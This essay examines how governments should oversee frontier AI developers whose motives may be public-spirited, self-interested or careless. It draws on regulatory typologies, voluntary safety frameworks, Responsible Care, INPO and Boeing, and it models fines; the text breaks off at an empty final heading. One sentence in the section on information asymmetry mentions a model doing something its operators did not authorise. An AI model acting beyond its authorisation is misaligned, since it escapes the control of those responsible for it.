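# Overseeing AI developers whose motives are mixed: trust, suspicion and carelessness

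## Why the motives of AI developers matter to the design of oversight

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. There are only a handful of these companies, most of them American or Chinese. Their models write software, do research and operate computers with little supervision, and the same abilities could help someone attack a computer network or build a biological weapon. Oversight of these companies includes the laws, reporting duties, inspections and outside tests that governments and other bodies use to try to reduce these dangers.

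Anyone who designs oversight of AI developers has to decide what to expect of them. A developer may put safety above its own advantage, it may care mostly about revenue and its lead over rivals and follow safety rules when that serves those interests, or it may mean well but handle safety badly. Outsiders cannot reliably tell which, and a rule that suits one kind of developer can fail with another. There are four broad views on what an overseer should presume before it has evidence: good faith, the worst, carelessness, or good faith that is withdrawn if evidence against the developer emerges.

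### What developers know and governments do not

The first problem is that developers know more about their models than outsiders do. A developer can train a model for months before anyone outside the company learns that it exists. Its staff test whether the model can, for example, find unknown flaws in software or guide a novice through dangerous laboratory work. Besides the results, they know how hard they looked, which tests they dropped and how much the scores moved when they changed the method, and they can leave most of these details out of published reports.

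Companies also use new models internally, to write code and run experiments, before releasing them to customers. A rule that takes effect at release does not cover this earlier use. When a model does something its operators did not authorise, the evidence is in the company's own logs. The company also knows how often its safeguards (the filters, monitors and access controls around a model) fail, and which weaknesses it has accepted.

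Governments can recover some of this by demanding documents, sending inspectors, protecting employees who speak out, or bringing in independent evaluators to test models or check a developer's safety claims. All of these methods still depend on the developer. Evaluators test the version of the model that the company gives them, and inspectors have to know which records to ask for. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, but they can only report incidents they notice.

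Other regulators also depend on what the people they regulate tell them. *Really Responsive Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) describes how English officials enforce fishing quotas. Boats work across a wide area and land their catch at many points on the coast, and inspectors reach only a small proportion of them. The quota system therefore relies heavily on what skippers say they caught. Skippers under-report extensively, and nobody can work out how many violations go undetected. An AI overseer has far fewer companies to watch, but experts can disagree about whether a test result shows that a model is dangerous, whereas undeclared cod is plainly a violation once an inspector finds it.

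Developers also lack a good deal of information themselves. The political scientist John Scholz (1997), in *Enforcement Policy and Corporate Misconduct*, points out that people generally discover an innovation's benefits long before its potential harms. Knowledge of the harm benefits everyone, including competitors, so no single company has enough reason to pay for it. A government that relies on disclosure can thus miss a danger because the company hid it or never looked for it.

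### Knaves, knights and pawns

The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the classic advice on motives in his 1742 essay *Of the Independency of Parliament*. He reported a maxim of political writers that, in designing a constitution, "every man ought to be supposed a knave" who acts only from private interest. The designer must therefore arrange offices and powers so that private interest leads the knave to serve the public. Otherwise citizens can rely only on their rulers' good will, which Hume considered no security.

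Hume endorsed the maxim but did not think people were really like this. He called it "false in fact" and admitted that this was somewhat strange. He explained that honour restrains a person who acts alone, but when many act together, a man's own party approves of whatever serves it, and he soon learns to despise the complaints of opponents. Because a senate decides by majority vote, once self-interest sways the majority, the whole senate acts as if it had no public-spirited member. *Are Two Knaves Better Than One?* (Farrant and Paganelli, 2005) restates the point about honour in modern terms. Someone who cheats alone takes all the damage to his reputation, while someone who cheats as one member of a large party takes a fraction of it and his colleagues take the rest.

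Hume was writing about courts and senates. His argument from voting does not apply neatly to a company, which has a chief executive and no majority vote, but his argument about honour does. An engineer who would never hide a safety failing of her own may go along when a department of several hundred hides one, particularly if everyone around her believes that the company's lead over its rivals is good for the world.

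Two and a half centuries later, the British social policy scholar Julian Le Grand (1997), in *Knights, Knaves or Pawns?*, added two types to the knave: the knight, who acts from public spirit, and the pawn, who passively accepts what the system provides. Writing about the British welfare state, he argued mainly that policy follows policy-makers' beliefs about motives, which they often hold without noticing. After 1945 they trusted doctors, teachers and officials to work for the public good, and expected patients, parents and council tenants to accept what they were given. Le Grand called this a system run by knights for pawns. By the early 1990s policy-makers had come to see nearly everyone as self-interested, and they made hospitals and schools compete for money.

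On his account, neither set of beliefs rested on evidence about how people behave. He conceded that his own history was in places closer to assertion than to established fact, because people do not write down assumptions they do not know they hold. Still, the claim extends easily to AI. Legislators who picture the heads of AI companies as conscientious scientists will write a different law from legislators who picture them as tobacco executives, and both groups may do so without checking whether their picture is accurate.

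### Gamers, maniacs and firms that cannot cope

Le Grand's scheme has no category for somebody who wants to do the right thing but fails. The pawn does not fit, because a pawn does not try. Two other typologies come closer to describing such a person.

*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006), a study of performance targets in England's National Health Service, expands the division between knights and knaves into four types. Saints disclose their own shortcomings, even though they may not share every goal of the people in charge. In 2000 St George's, a London hospital trust, twice drew attention to runs of poor results in its heart and lung transplant programme, and it suspended the work before the government withdrew its status as a transplant centre. Honest triers neither volunteer their failures nor manipulate the figures. The children's heart unit in Bristol, for example,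 did not conceal its very high death rate. Reactive gamers broadly share the official goals but will exploit a target if they have a reason and an opportunity. When the government required family doctors to see patients within 48 hours, many local health bodies refused to book any appointment further ahead than that. Rational maniacs reject the goals altogether and manipulate data to hide what they are doing, as did Harold Shipman, a family doctor who killed at least 215 of his patients.

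The other typology comes from the regulation of private business, and Baldwin and Black credit it to Robert Kagan and the same John Scholz. In 1984, after interviews with American regulators and companies, Kagan and Scholz described three kinds of firm that break the law. An amoral calculator breaks a rule when it expects to gain more than it will lose, so the regulator should act as a policeman and impose penalties that outweigh the gain. A political citizen generally obeys the law but breaks rules it finds unreasonable, so the regulator should act as a politician who explains the rule, bargains over it and sometimes changes it. An organisationally incompetent firm breaks rules because its managers did not know about them or failed to supervise their staff, so the regulator should act as a consultant and teach it. Kagan and Scholz warned that enforcement designed for only one kind of firm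 backfires when the violation has another cause. Baldwin and Black note that later fieldwork has cast doubt on how clearly the causes can be told apart.

Three kinds of AI developer are enough here. A saint puts safety above its own advantage and discloses its failings unasked. A knave complies only when doing so serves its interests. A careless developer means well enough but lacks the skill, attention or organisation to comply. A political citizen can be any of the three, since a company may fight a safety rule from conviction or from interest and will give much the same public reasons either way.

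*Should Citizens of a Welfare State Be Transformed into “Queens”?* (2005), a review of Le Grand's later book, stresses that the word "knave" does not automatically imply illegal activity. A knave may obey every law as long as the penalties are high enough. A malicious developer, by contrast, wants the harm or will accept any penalty, so no change in the payoffs will alter its behaviour. The closest case in the literature on business regulation is an organisation that cares neither for its duties nor for its own profit, which the lawyer Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite discuss in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Regulators had told Braithwaite about nursing home owners who so resented instruction that they let the state put them out of business rather than comply, though he never met one himself. Ayres and Braithwaite see no use in a bigger fine against such an owner. The regulator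 needs the power to stop the activity, for instance by taking away the licence or moving the residents out.

A careless developer responds to penalties differently from a calculating one. Scholz reports that American plants became safer after a workplace inspection that ended in a penalty, but that the size of the penalty made little difference. A calculating firm ought to care about the size. Scholz attributes the improvement to the inspection drawing managers' attention to hazards they had overlooked and would have wanted to fix anyway. The penalties were small, so the finding doesn't show what a very large fine would do. He adds that such oversights are most likely where warning signs are rare and hard to read, and where accidents are infrequent but very damaging. The dangers that most worry people who study frontier AI fit this description fairly well.

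These distinctions affect how to read a developer's reports. Suppose a company announces that its new model has passed every test in its safety framework, the published account of which dangers the company tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Bevan and Hood list four things that a good report can mean to controllers who do not know which types they are dealing with, and all four apply to AI. The model may be safe. It may be safe on the dangers in the framework because the company moved staff away from other dangers. The staff may have met the letter of the tests while leaving the danger in place, which is gaming. Or the model may have failed and somebody altered the figures. The report would look the same in all four cases. Bevan and Hood do not list a fifth possibility, which arises with careless developers. The tests may have been too weak to find the danger, and nobody at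 the company realised.

### One company, several selves

All of these typologies sort whole people or whole organisations. Braithwaite's fieldwork in nursing homes gave him reason to doubt that either is so consistent. A home that looked like an unscrupulous profit-maker one month could look like a good citizen the next, sometimes simply because the inspector was dealing with a different manager.

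Individual managers had mixed motives too. Braithwaite spent three days watching an administrator who had wept when inspectors gave her their adverse findings. She cared deeply about her residents, but she also watched the home's finances, enjoyed her power and resented having her orders questioned. The inspectors tried to appeal to her caring side without provoking her dictatorial side. At another meeting, an administrator made everyone laugh by saying that the staff should not succeed "in a hurry" in helping a certain resident become independent, because the home would lose money. Medicaid, the American public insurance programme, paid more for residents who needed more care. Ayres and Braithwaite conclude that business executives have both profit-maximising and law-abiding selves, and that which one prevails depends on the moment and the context, which includes the regulator's own manner.

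Few researchers have followed this up. Almond and van Erp (2020), in *Regulation and Governance versus Criminology*, complain that scholars of regulation tend to treat each firm as a uniform actor with easily identified motives. Of the 46 empirical and case studies that the field's journal, *Regulation & Governance*, published between 2015 and 2017, they found nine that explicitly addressed motives and dynamics within the firm or a broader range of people. The case for several selves therefore rests largely on interviews and observation in nursing homes, coal mines and drug companies. This evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't show how often each self appears.

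An AI developer could plausibly be well-intentioned, self-interested and careless at once, because its teams may behave differently. The people who test a model for dangerous abilities may want to publish every result, while the team in charge of the launch wants to withhold the awkward ones. A third team may have accidentally misconfigured the access controls. There may be no single answer to which kind of developer such a company is, so an overseer might do better to ask which part of the company a given rule will affect.

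### What it would take for a regime to be robust

Le Grand responded to ignorance about motives by looking for policies that do not depend on guessing them correctly, which he called robust. An AI oversight regime is robust in this sense if it gives tolerable results whichever kind of developer the overseer faces, even if it gives ideal results for none.

A design can easily miss that standard, as two deliberately crude regimes show. Under pure trust, the government asks developers to report on themselves and believes their reports. Under pure policing, it sets detailed rules, looks for breaches and punishes every one it finds, but offers no advice.

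| Developer | Pure trust | Pure policing |
|---|---|---|
| Saint | Works: it reports its own failings | Tolerable at best: it spends effort on proving compliance and may lose good will |
| Knave | Fails: it reports only what helps it | Works where inspectors can see and penalties outweigh the gain; elsewhere the knave games the rules |
| Careless developer | Fails: it reports honestly but misses the danger | Fails where the company lacks skill, which a fine does not supply |

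If Scholz is right that an inspection helps simply by pointing out a hazard, pure policing works better with the careless developer than the table shows. But the inspector has to know about the hazard first, and with a new kind of model the inspector may know as little about it as the company does.

Scholars disagree about how strict rules affect people who are already well motivated. Farrant and Paganelli hold that if people are angels, rules made for knaves will be either unnecessary or somewhat inefficient, which would make suspicion a low-risk precaution. Ayres and Braithwaite think suspicion does more harm, because people who see themselves as responsible resent being treated as if only punishment could move them, and may stop regulating themselves. Le Grand explores the disagreement through an imaginary hospital where most doctors are devoted and a few spend their days on the golf course.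 Performance-related pay gets the golfers to work and seems at first not to change the devoted doctors. But a devoted doctor whose pay suddenly jumps may wonder whether she had been undervaluing herself, and start to pursue her own advantage. If she does, the hospital depends on a pay scheme that nobody can manipulate, and Le Grand doubted that such schemes are easy to build.

He did find some robust policies already at work. Under two NHS schemes, the state helped family doctors to buy or improve their own surgeries. Better premises appealed to the knight in a doctor because they served patients, and to the knave because they raised the value of the doctor's property. Spending through the schemes came to about £6,500 a year per doctor, compared with £620 on the upkeep of doctors' suites in health centres. The figures do not show which motive moved the doctors, but the state did not need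 to know. This kind of arrangement will be harder to copy in AI oversight, because a developer that discloses a dangerous test result may help the public but harm itself.

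## The case for presuming good faith

People who would presume good faith accept that disclosure can cost a developer money. But they point out that developers sometimes publish alarming test results anyway, and they expect a company to be less candid if it sees its regulator as an opponent. They think a government should ask developers to manage the risks of their own models and tell the public what they find, and should not impose binding rules until it knows what they should contain.

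### Four premises

The argument begins with the developers' expertise, which even their critics acknowledge. ARI, an advocacy group that wants mandatory standards, accepts in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that the leading companies have deep technical expertise. Ayobami (2025), in *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, argues for binding rules but thinks developers are currently better placed than regulators to judge what their models can do. This expertise supports giving developers a large part in oversight, but it doesn't show that they should make the final decisions, since experts can advise whoever does.

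The next premise is that rules written early will be wrong. Several laws and bills decide which models they cover by how much computing power was used to train them. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that many such thresholds would have missed the first "reasoning" models, which were plainly at the frontier but owed much of their ability to a later stage of training. A company's own rules go out of date too, but it can rewrite them in weeks. Anthropic lists new versions of its safety framework that took effect on 29 April, 26 May and 8 July 2026. No legislature works that fast, though the same speed also lets a company weaken its rules.

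Defenders of good faith also hold that many people in these companies care about safety for its own sake. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, recalls working on AI's risks as early as 2016, long before he helped to found Anthropic. Someone acting in bad faith could write the same, so actions that involve a sacrifice are better evidence. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which is generally critical of the industry, records that Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model and lost the contract. If enough employees feel this way, they can do much of the overseer's work, because an engineer can object to a sloppy test months before an inspector could.

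Finally, cooperation is supposed to yield information that compulsion does not. A legal demand produces the documents it names, whereas a person who trusts the official across the table may mention a worry that nobody has written down. Ball adds that companies hesitate to give commercially sensitive information to a regulator who might use it against them. There is some evidence for this premise. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, found that OpenAI and Anthropic had signed voluntary agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, direct access to their models for testing. But they found no comparable sharing with government at the other 14 companies they examined. (Ayres and Braithwaite's worry that suspicion weakens good will, an effect called crowding out, needs evidence of its own.)

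### Who holds the view, and how much they really trust

Hardly anyone defends relying on trust alone. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, including commitments to test models before release and protect them from theft. Apple signed in 2024. The commitments were a stopgap, which the companies said they intended to keep until regulations on the same issues came into force. Wang and colleagues criticise the results but still see advantages in voluntary measures, which let companies try different approaches, pursue aims other than minimising legal risk, and apply one policy across countries with different laws.

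Anthropic calls its framework voluntary, but Amodei's essay sets out principles for AI legislation as well as the steps his company has taken without being asked. He writes that safety depends on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong, and by adding "or required" he concedes much of the good-faith position.

Ball offers the most developed alternative to a government regulator. He fears that a single agency would give every profession threatened by AI, from lawyers to teachers, one place to lobby for slower or less useful products, and that Congress might underfund it. Under his plan, a government commission licenses several private bodies to set safety standards, and each developer chooses whether to sign up with one. The body audits the developer every year, and in return people harmed by a customer's misuse of the developer's models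 cannot sue the developer for damages. A developer loses this protection if it is reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If a private body ignores breaches, the commission can revoke its licence, which removes the protection from every developer the body has certified, including the careful ones. Ball hopes this will stop developers from choosing the most lenient body.

This involves little trust, since Ball presumes good faith mainly in making membership voluntary. A developer acting in bad faith will join if it fears lawsuits more than audits. Otherwise it will stay out and face ordinary liability law, which Ball considers unpredictable and unsuitable for governing frontier development. A commission may also be less willing to use the collective penalty the more innocent developers it would hit.

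### How a good-faith regime works

In practice, the most capable models have mostly been under a simpler regime than Ball's. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI. It describes the leading developers' voluntary commitments as the mechanism in operation for these models, and as the weakest design of the six.

The company starts by writing a safety framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) summarises what twenty companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They would set thresholds at which a model's risks became intolerable, explain what they would do if a model reached them, and not develop or deploy a model if they could not bring its risks back down. Most frameworks therefore have an if-then form. If tests show that a model could, for example, help a novice make a biological weapon,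 the company must have certain safeguards in place before it goes further. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's earlier policy worked this way, requiring particular safety and security measures for each level of capability.

The company then runs its own tests, and someone senior decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and recommends what to do, but Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that OpenAI's leaders can decide without the group. Afterwards the company publishes a summary, usually called a system card or model card, and chooses what to leave out.

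The last step is self-correction, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives an example. In February 2026 the company set a goal of finding ways around its own chemical and biological weapons safeguards at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders who look for them in return for rewards. It built an automated system, compared the results with those of outsiders who had attacked its biological weapons safeguards between April and September, and declared the goal met in October, almost three months early. A conscientious developer would do this, but Anthropic chose the goal, designed the comparison and judged the result itself. A careless developer could report the same success after a weak comparison.

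### How far AI companies have kept their word

Wang and colleagues turned the White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence of each in what 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. The average company satisfied 53% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model and could be copied by a thief.

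These scores measure visible compliance, so a company that guards its weights well but keeps quiet about how, for sound security reasons, may score poorly. Other scores are too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for helping people recognise AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they made no models of that kind. The scores also can't show whether the promises changed anything, since companies might have done the same without them.

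The Seoul promises are easier to check, because each company promised to publish a framework. By late 2025, eight of the twenty had not done so, including all three Chinese signatories. Stelling and colleagues graded the other twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The standard is severe for a young field, but a company that copied its peers' best provision on each criterion would have scored 54%, so most could have promised far more without inventing anything. In many frameworks, the company says only that it "may consider" an important step such as pausing. None of the twelve companies promised not to interfere with outside evaluators' reports.

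Stelling and colleagues graded what companies had written, but a company may do more or less than it writes. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, tried to grade conduct as well. In July 2026 its seven outside reviewers gave no company a grade above C+ and failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. They found almost no genuinely independent review of companies' safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders had finished testing only after a period of broad use inside the company. The institute admits that it had to assume companies' official reports were truthful, so its grades also depend on a presumption of good faith.

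Several companies have weakened their safety promises, so inexperience may not fully explain the industry's low grades. In February 2025 xAI promised to have outsiders test its safeguards and to notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency. By August it had dropped the outside tests and wrote only that it "may notify" the authorities, and Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes. OpenAI's early framework set up a team effort to look for kinds of danger nobody had yet listed, but its later one does not. Ayobami notes that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card after promising to report its models' capabilities and limits. The Future of Life Institute adds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes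 that the voluntary system began to erode before governments had a durable replacement. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish frameworks, but the developers still write the frameworks themselves.

Anthropic is the hardest case to judge, because it came first in two of these three assessments. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's original policy, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work falls behind. In a comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one outsider recalls Anthropic employees telling him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy was a binding commitment. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped the unilateral pledge (Anthropic, 2026). Unlike xAI, Anthropic explained its change at length. According to Semafor's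 *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said such commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The old promise had also been weaker than it sounded. Ayobami points to a footnote in the 2025 version that already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival reached the same danger level without adequate ones.

Then, on 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep pace (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It had withdrawn a promise to pause nine months earlier, so no promise required it to do this. Defenders of good faith can fairly argue that the pause is better evidence of Anthropic's motives than any document, since pausing costs money. But a pause in general release need not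 stop a company from training models or using them internally, and Anthropic can end this one when it likes. Someone who trusted Anthropic's character in February would have been pleased by the pause, but would have had no way to predict or enforce it.

### Three industries that oversaw themselves

Other dangerous industries have tried versions of the same approach for longer. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Chemical companies in Canada, and soon afterwards in the United States, responded with a programme called Responsible Care. Members of the American trade association promised to follow codes on pollution, plant safety and dealings with neighbours. For the programme's first decade or so, members assessed their own progress, and the association did not require outside checks or publicly punish those that fell behind.

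The management scholars Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using the toxic emissions that American plants must report to the government. Companies that polluted more than was typical for their industry were more likely to belong. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that without explicit penalties, such a scheme tends to attract companies that want the reputation without the effort. The trade association later made members obtain certification from outside auditors.

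Accidents are a partial exception. Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran, in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), found that Responsible Care reduced accidents at members' plants. A likely reason is that an explosion damages the company's own plant, while emissions harm its neighbours. If so, good faith works best where carelessness hurts the company itself. Regulators could then rely on it much more to prevent AI failures that annoy paying customers than to prevent a model from helping a stranger build a weapon.

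The American nuclear industry did better. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff borrowed from other utilities, visit each plant roughly every two years, watch the operators at work and grade what they see. INPO keeps the grades from the public but shows them to the assembled chief executives, so each knows how the others rank. The industry's insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums. Joseph Rees explains in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that the executives put up with this because they believed another serious accident at any plant could end nuclear power everywhere.

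Even so, peer pressure sometimes failed. INPO criticised the managers of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the public regulator, shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote a blunt letter to the utility's board, and the utility's top executives soon left. American reactors had far fewer emergency shutdowns by the 1990s than in 1980, but the commission was also tightening its rules during those years, so nobody can say how much INPO contributed.

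Boeing's 737 MAX shows the risk of presuming good faith. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lacks the staff to check every part of a new airliner, so it lets manufacturers' employees approve much of the design on its behalf. By the time of the MAX, Boeing chose and managed these employees itself. The aircraft had new software that could push its nose down based on a single sensor's reading. The software helped cause two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. A 2020 report by a committee of the House of Representatives found that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA and that some of the employees acting for the regulator had known of problems and not passed them on. In a 2016 company survey, about four in ten respondents had perceived undue pressure. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software, although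 a jury acquitted the only one prosecutors charged.

These three industries differ in too many ways to offer a neat lesson, but neither fear of shared disgrace nor a strong regulator is enough on its own. Chemical companies had that fear after Bhopal, and the FAA could have grounded the MAX at any time. INPO had experts from outside the company who looked at the work itself, backed by a regulator that kept its own inspectors at the plants. The other two lacked this combination. Nobody from outside inspected Responsible Care's members in its early years, and many of the people who checked Boeing's work depended on Boeing for their careers.

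By that test, AI is still closer to early Responsible Care. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) provides for external review of the company's risk reports, a step towards INPO. But if the company ignores the findings, a reviewer it invited has no equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to turn to.

### What competition does to a company that holds back

The nuclear utilities also faced less competition than AI developers do. In the 1980s most of them sold electricity in their own territories, so a utility that closed a reactor for repairs did not lose customers to a neighbour. A frontier developer that holds back a model can lose customers, investors and staff to rivals within months.

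This pressure acts on saints as well as knaves. A saint that believes its closest rival is less careful may honestly conclude that carrying on is safer than pausing alone, because the rival would build the dangerous model anyway, perhaps a little later. Semafor reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no single company can slow development without help from regulators. They may well be right, but a knave would say the same thing.

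Once companies write this reasoning into their frameworks, standards can fall. Stelling and colleagues warn that several developers measure their own risks against those of competitors. If each company may relax a safeguard when a rival lacks it, each relaxation permits the next, even if nobody has a bad motive. By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. But the Future of Life Institute observes that they attached heavy conditions. Companies in several countries would have to stop at the same time on verifiable terms, and none promised to go first.

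The obvious solution is for the companies to agree to slow down, but that may be illegal. On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down together, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly backed him the same day. Six days later four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued in a federal court in California on behalf of paying subscribers across the country. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they allege that the rivals agreed their progress "should be slower than competition would otherwise produce", and that this makes a subscription worth less. Their lawyer also argued that private, self-serving agreements between powerful companies should not control safety.

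The plaintiffs still have to show that four public statements amounted to an agreement, but the threat of such suits is enough to make a company's lawyers nervous about joint restraint. Amodei had foreseen this problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations, while Altman replied that the work need not wait for one. Ball's private bodies would help a little, since they could pass safety information between rivals who are afraid to exchange it directly. The plaintiffs do not object to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption, but that route depends on the government's willingness to act, and President Trump had already rejected the calls for regulation.

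## The case for presuming the worst

The case for presuming the worst is that wrongly trusting AI developers could do far more harm than wrongly suspecting them. Strict rules would waste some time and money if every developer proved conscientious, but lax rules could allow enormous damage if one proved unscrupulous. This argument does not require a low opinion of developers. Someone can admire Anthropic for giving up a Pentagon contract and still want the law to be ready for a company that would never give up anything.

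### Why plan for someone worse than average

In *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Analysis*, the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan (1985) defend Hume's maxim with an everyday example. Someone who wants a house built will ask about builders' reputations and avoid anyone who seems likely to cheat. Once she has found a builder she trusts, she goes to a lawyer and, for the purposes of the contract, treats the builder as a rogue who will defraud her if he can. She still trusts him, but the contract exists to deal with cheating, so whoever drafts it has to plan for a builder who would cheat.

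This explains why rules should cover bad conduct, but not how much weight to give it, which Brennan and Buchanan address with an argument about averages. If half of all monopolists restricted output to maximize profit, and the other half behaved like competitive firms out of public spirit, the average restriction would be half the full amount. With a straight demand curve, the loss to society grows with the square of the restriction, so an analyst who treated every monopolist as average would predict a quarter of the maximum loss. The true figure would be half, because half of the monopolists would do the full damage and the rest would do none. To get the right total, the analyst would have to assume that every monopolist restricts output by about 71% of the full amount, which is worse than the average of 50%.

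The same reasoning applies to AI if harm grows faster than neglect. Harm probably does grow faster where several safeguards protect against one danger. If three independent safeguards each fail one time in ten, all three fail together one time in a thousand. If neglect doubles each failure rate, they fail together eight times in a thousand. But once a thief has copied a model's weights, further carelessness with the same file adds little harm, and planning for the average developer would then overstate the harm.

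Levy (2002), in *Robust Institutions*, compares worst-case design to insurance. The designer gives up some performance in the ideal case to limit the loss if the ideal fails. Central planning is his example of an institution without that limit. Many economists thought a planned economy could outperform a market, but they assumed planners would ignore their own interests, and few asked what would happen if the planners didn't. Levy's reasoning suits AI oversight in one respect, because it works even when nobody can estimate the probability of the bad case.

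Lawyers know the knave as the "bad man". In *The Path of the Law* (1897), the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes told his audience that to understand the law and nothing else, they should look at it like a bad man who cares only about what the courts will do to him. Holmes was giving advice on studying law, and he asked his listeners not to mistake it for cynicism. Economists later used the idea to design penalties that would make a purely selfish person behave well, assuming that good people would behave well anyway.

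Stone (2016), in *Legal Design for the "Good Man"*, disputes the assumption about good people. She imagines factory owners who would each profit most from emitting 150 units of pollution. A selfish owner emits all 150, while a conscientious one emits only 50 because he thinks any more is wrong. The government then bans emissions above 100, with a fine large enough to make the selfish owner cut back to 100. But if the conscientious owner believes that experts chose the limit, he may conclude that 100 units must be harmless and double his emissions. In the same way, an AI developer that tests for ten dangers might stop testing for five of them if the law lists only the other five. Stone's example shows how this could happen, but not how often it does. Whether suspicion itself weakens good will is a separate question.

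### Does AI fit the argument?

For AI, the argument depends first on the possible harm being very large. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) reports that a growing number of experts think advanced AI could cause catastrophes on the scale of human extinction. We have no record of such disasters from which to calculate the odds, but strict rules can be worthwhile even if the odds are low. Suppose that waiting for approval costs $50 million per release, that one developer in ten is a knave, and that approval prevents all the harm a knave would do. Approval then pays for itself if the average knave's release would cause at least $500 million of harm. A 1-in-200 chance of a $100 billion disaster would be enough. The argument therefore supports strict rules for someone who puts the chance at 1 in 20, but not for someone who puts it at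 1 in 20,000.

High stakes can also count against caution. In *Optimizing Constitutionalism*, Vermeule recalls that Alexander Hamilton opposed a ban on peacetime armies in the American constitution. Supporters of the ban feared that rulers might turn an army on their own citizens. Hamilton replied that a country without an army would invite foreign invaders, who would also threaten citizens' liberty. A long approval process could similarly delay a model that would have found and fixed software flaws before attackers exploited them.

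The premise about commercial pressure is better supported, given what a developer can lose by holding back a model. Brennan and Buchanan explain how a few knaves can make everyone else behave like them. In their example, a player gains a dollar by exploiting a cooperative partner, but avoids losing twenty by refusing to cooperate with an exploiter. A mildly unselfish player will cooperate only if she expects nine in ten of the people she meets to do the same, so if she can't tell cooperators from exploiters, a modest minority of exploiters is enough to stop her. Companies don't always give in to this pressure, as Anthropic's pause in November 2026 suggests. Still, an overseer has reason to prepare for knavish conduct even from companies whose staff are not knaves.

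The small number of frontier developers is a weaker reason to presume the worst than it seems. One reckless company may be enough to cause a disaster, but the chance that at least one is reckless rises with the number of companies. If each has an independent one-in-ten chance of being reckless, the chance that at least one is reckless is 41% with five companies and 88% with twenty. A small industry does make strict oversight affordable, because a government can keep inspectors at five companies far more easily than at fifty thousand factories. However, a government that watches five companies that closely will also get to know them, so it will have less need to rely on presumptions about them.

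### When a fine deters a knave

A knave complies if the chance that the overseer catches it, multiplied by the penalty, is at least as large as the gain from breaking the rule. With *p* for the chance, *F* for the penalty and *G* for the gain, the condition is:

*p* × *F* ≥ *G*

Suppose a developer would earn an extra $50 million by releasing a model before finishing the required tests, and the law caps the fine at $1 million. Even if the regulator is certain to find out, the developer pays $1 million and keeps $49 million. More inspectors would make no difference, because detection is already certain. To deter the developer, the fine would have to be at least $50 million if detection were certain, $100 million if the regulator caught half of all breaches, and $500 million if it caught one in ten.

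Holmes asked what difference a bad man would see between a fine and a tax of the same amount. In this example he would see none, and the fine is in effect a 2% tax on early release. The cap also means that a company already willing to pay the maximum for skipping one test has no reason to run the others.

In practice a breach can cost a company more than the fine, because it may also lose contracts or face lawsuits. If it expects these losses to reach $49 million, it will comply. The law might also count each day as a separate breach, so that a $1 million fine reaches $50 million in fifty days. A more direct remedy is to take away the gain, by making the developer withdraw the model until it has finished the tests and hand over what it earned by shipping early. The developer would then have little to gain from skipping the tests, and even a small fine might deter it.

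All of this assumes a company that does the calculation, which a careless developer may not.

### When the harm is more than the company could pay

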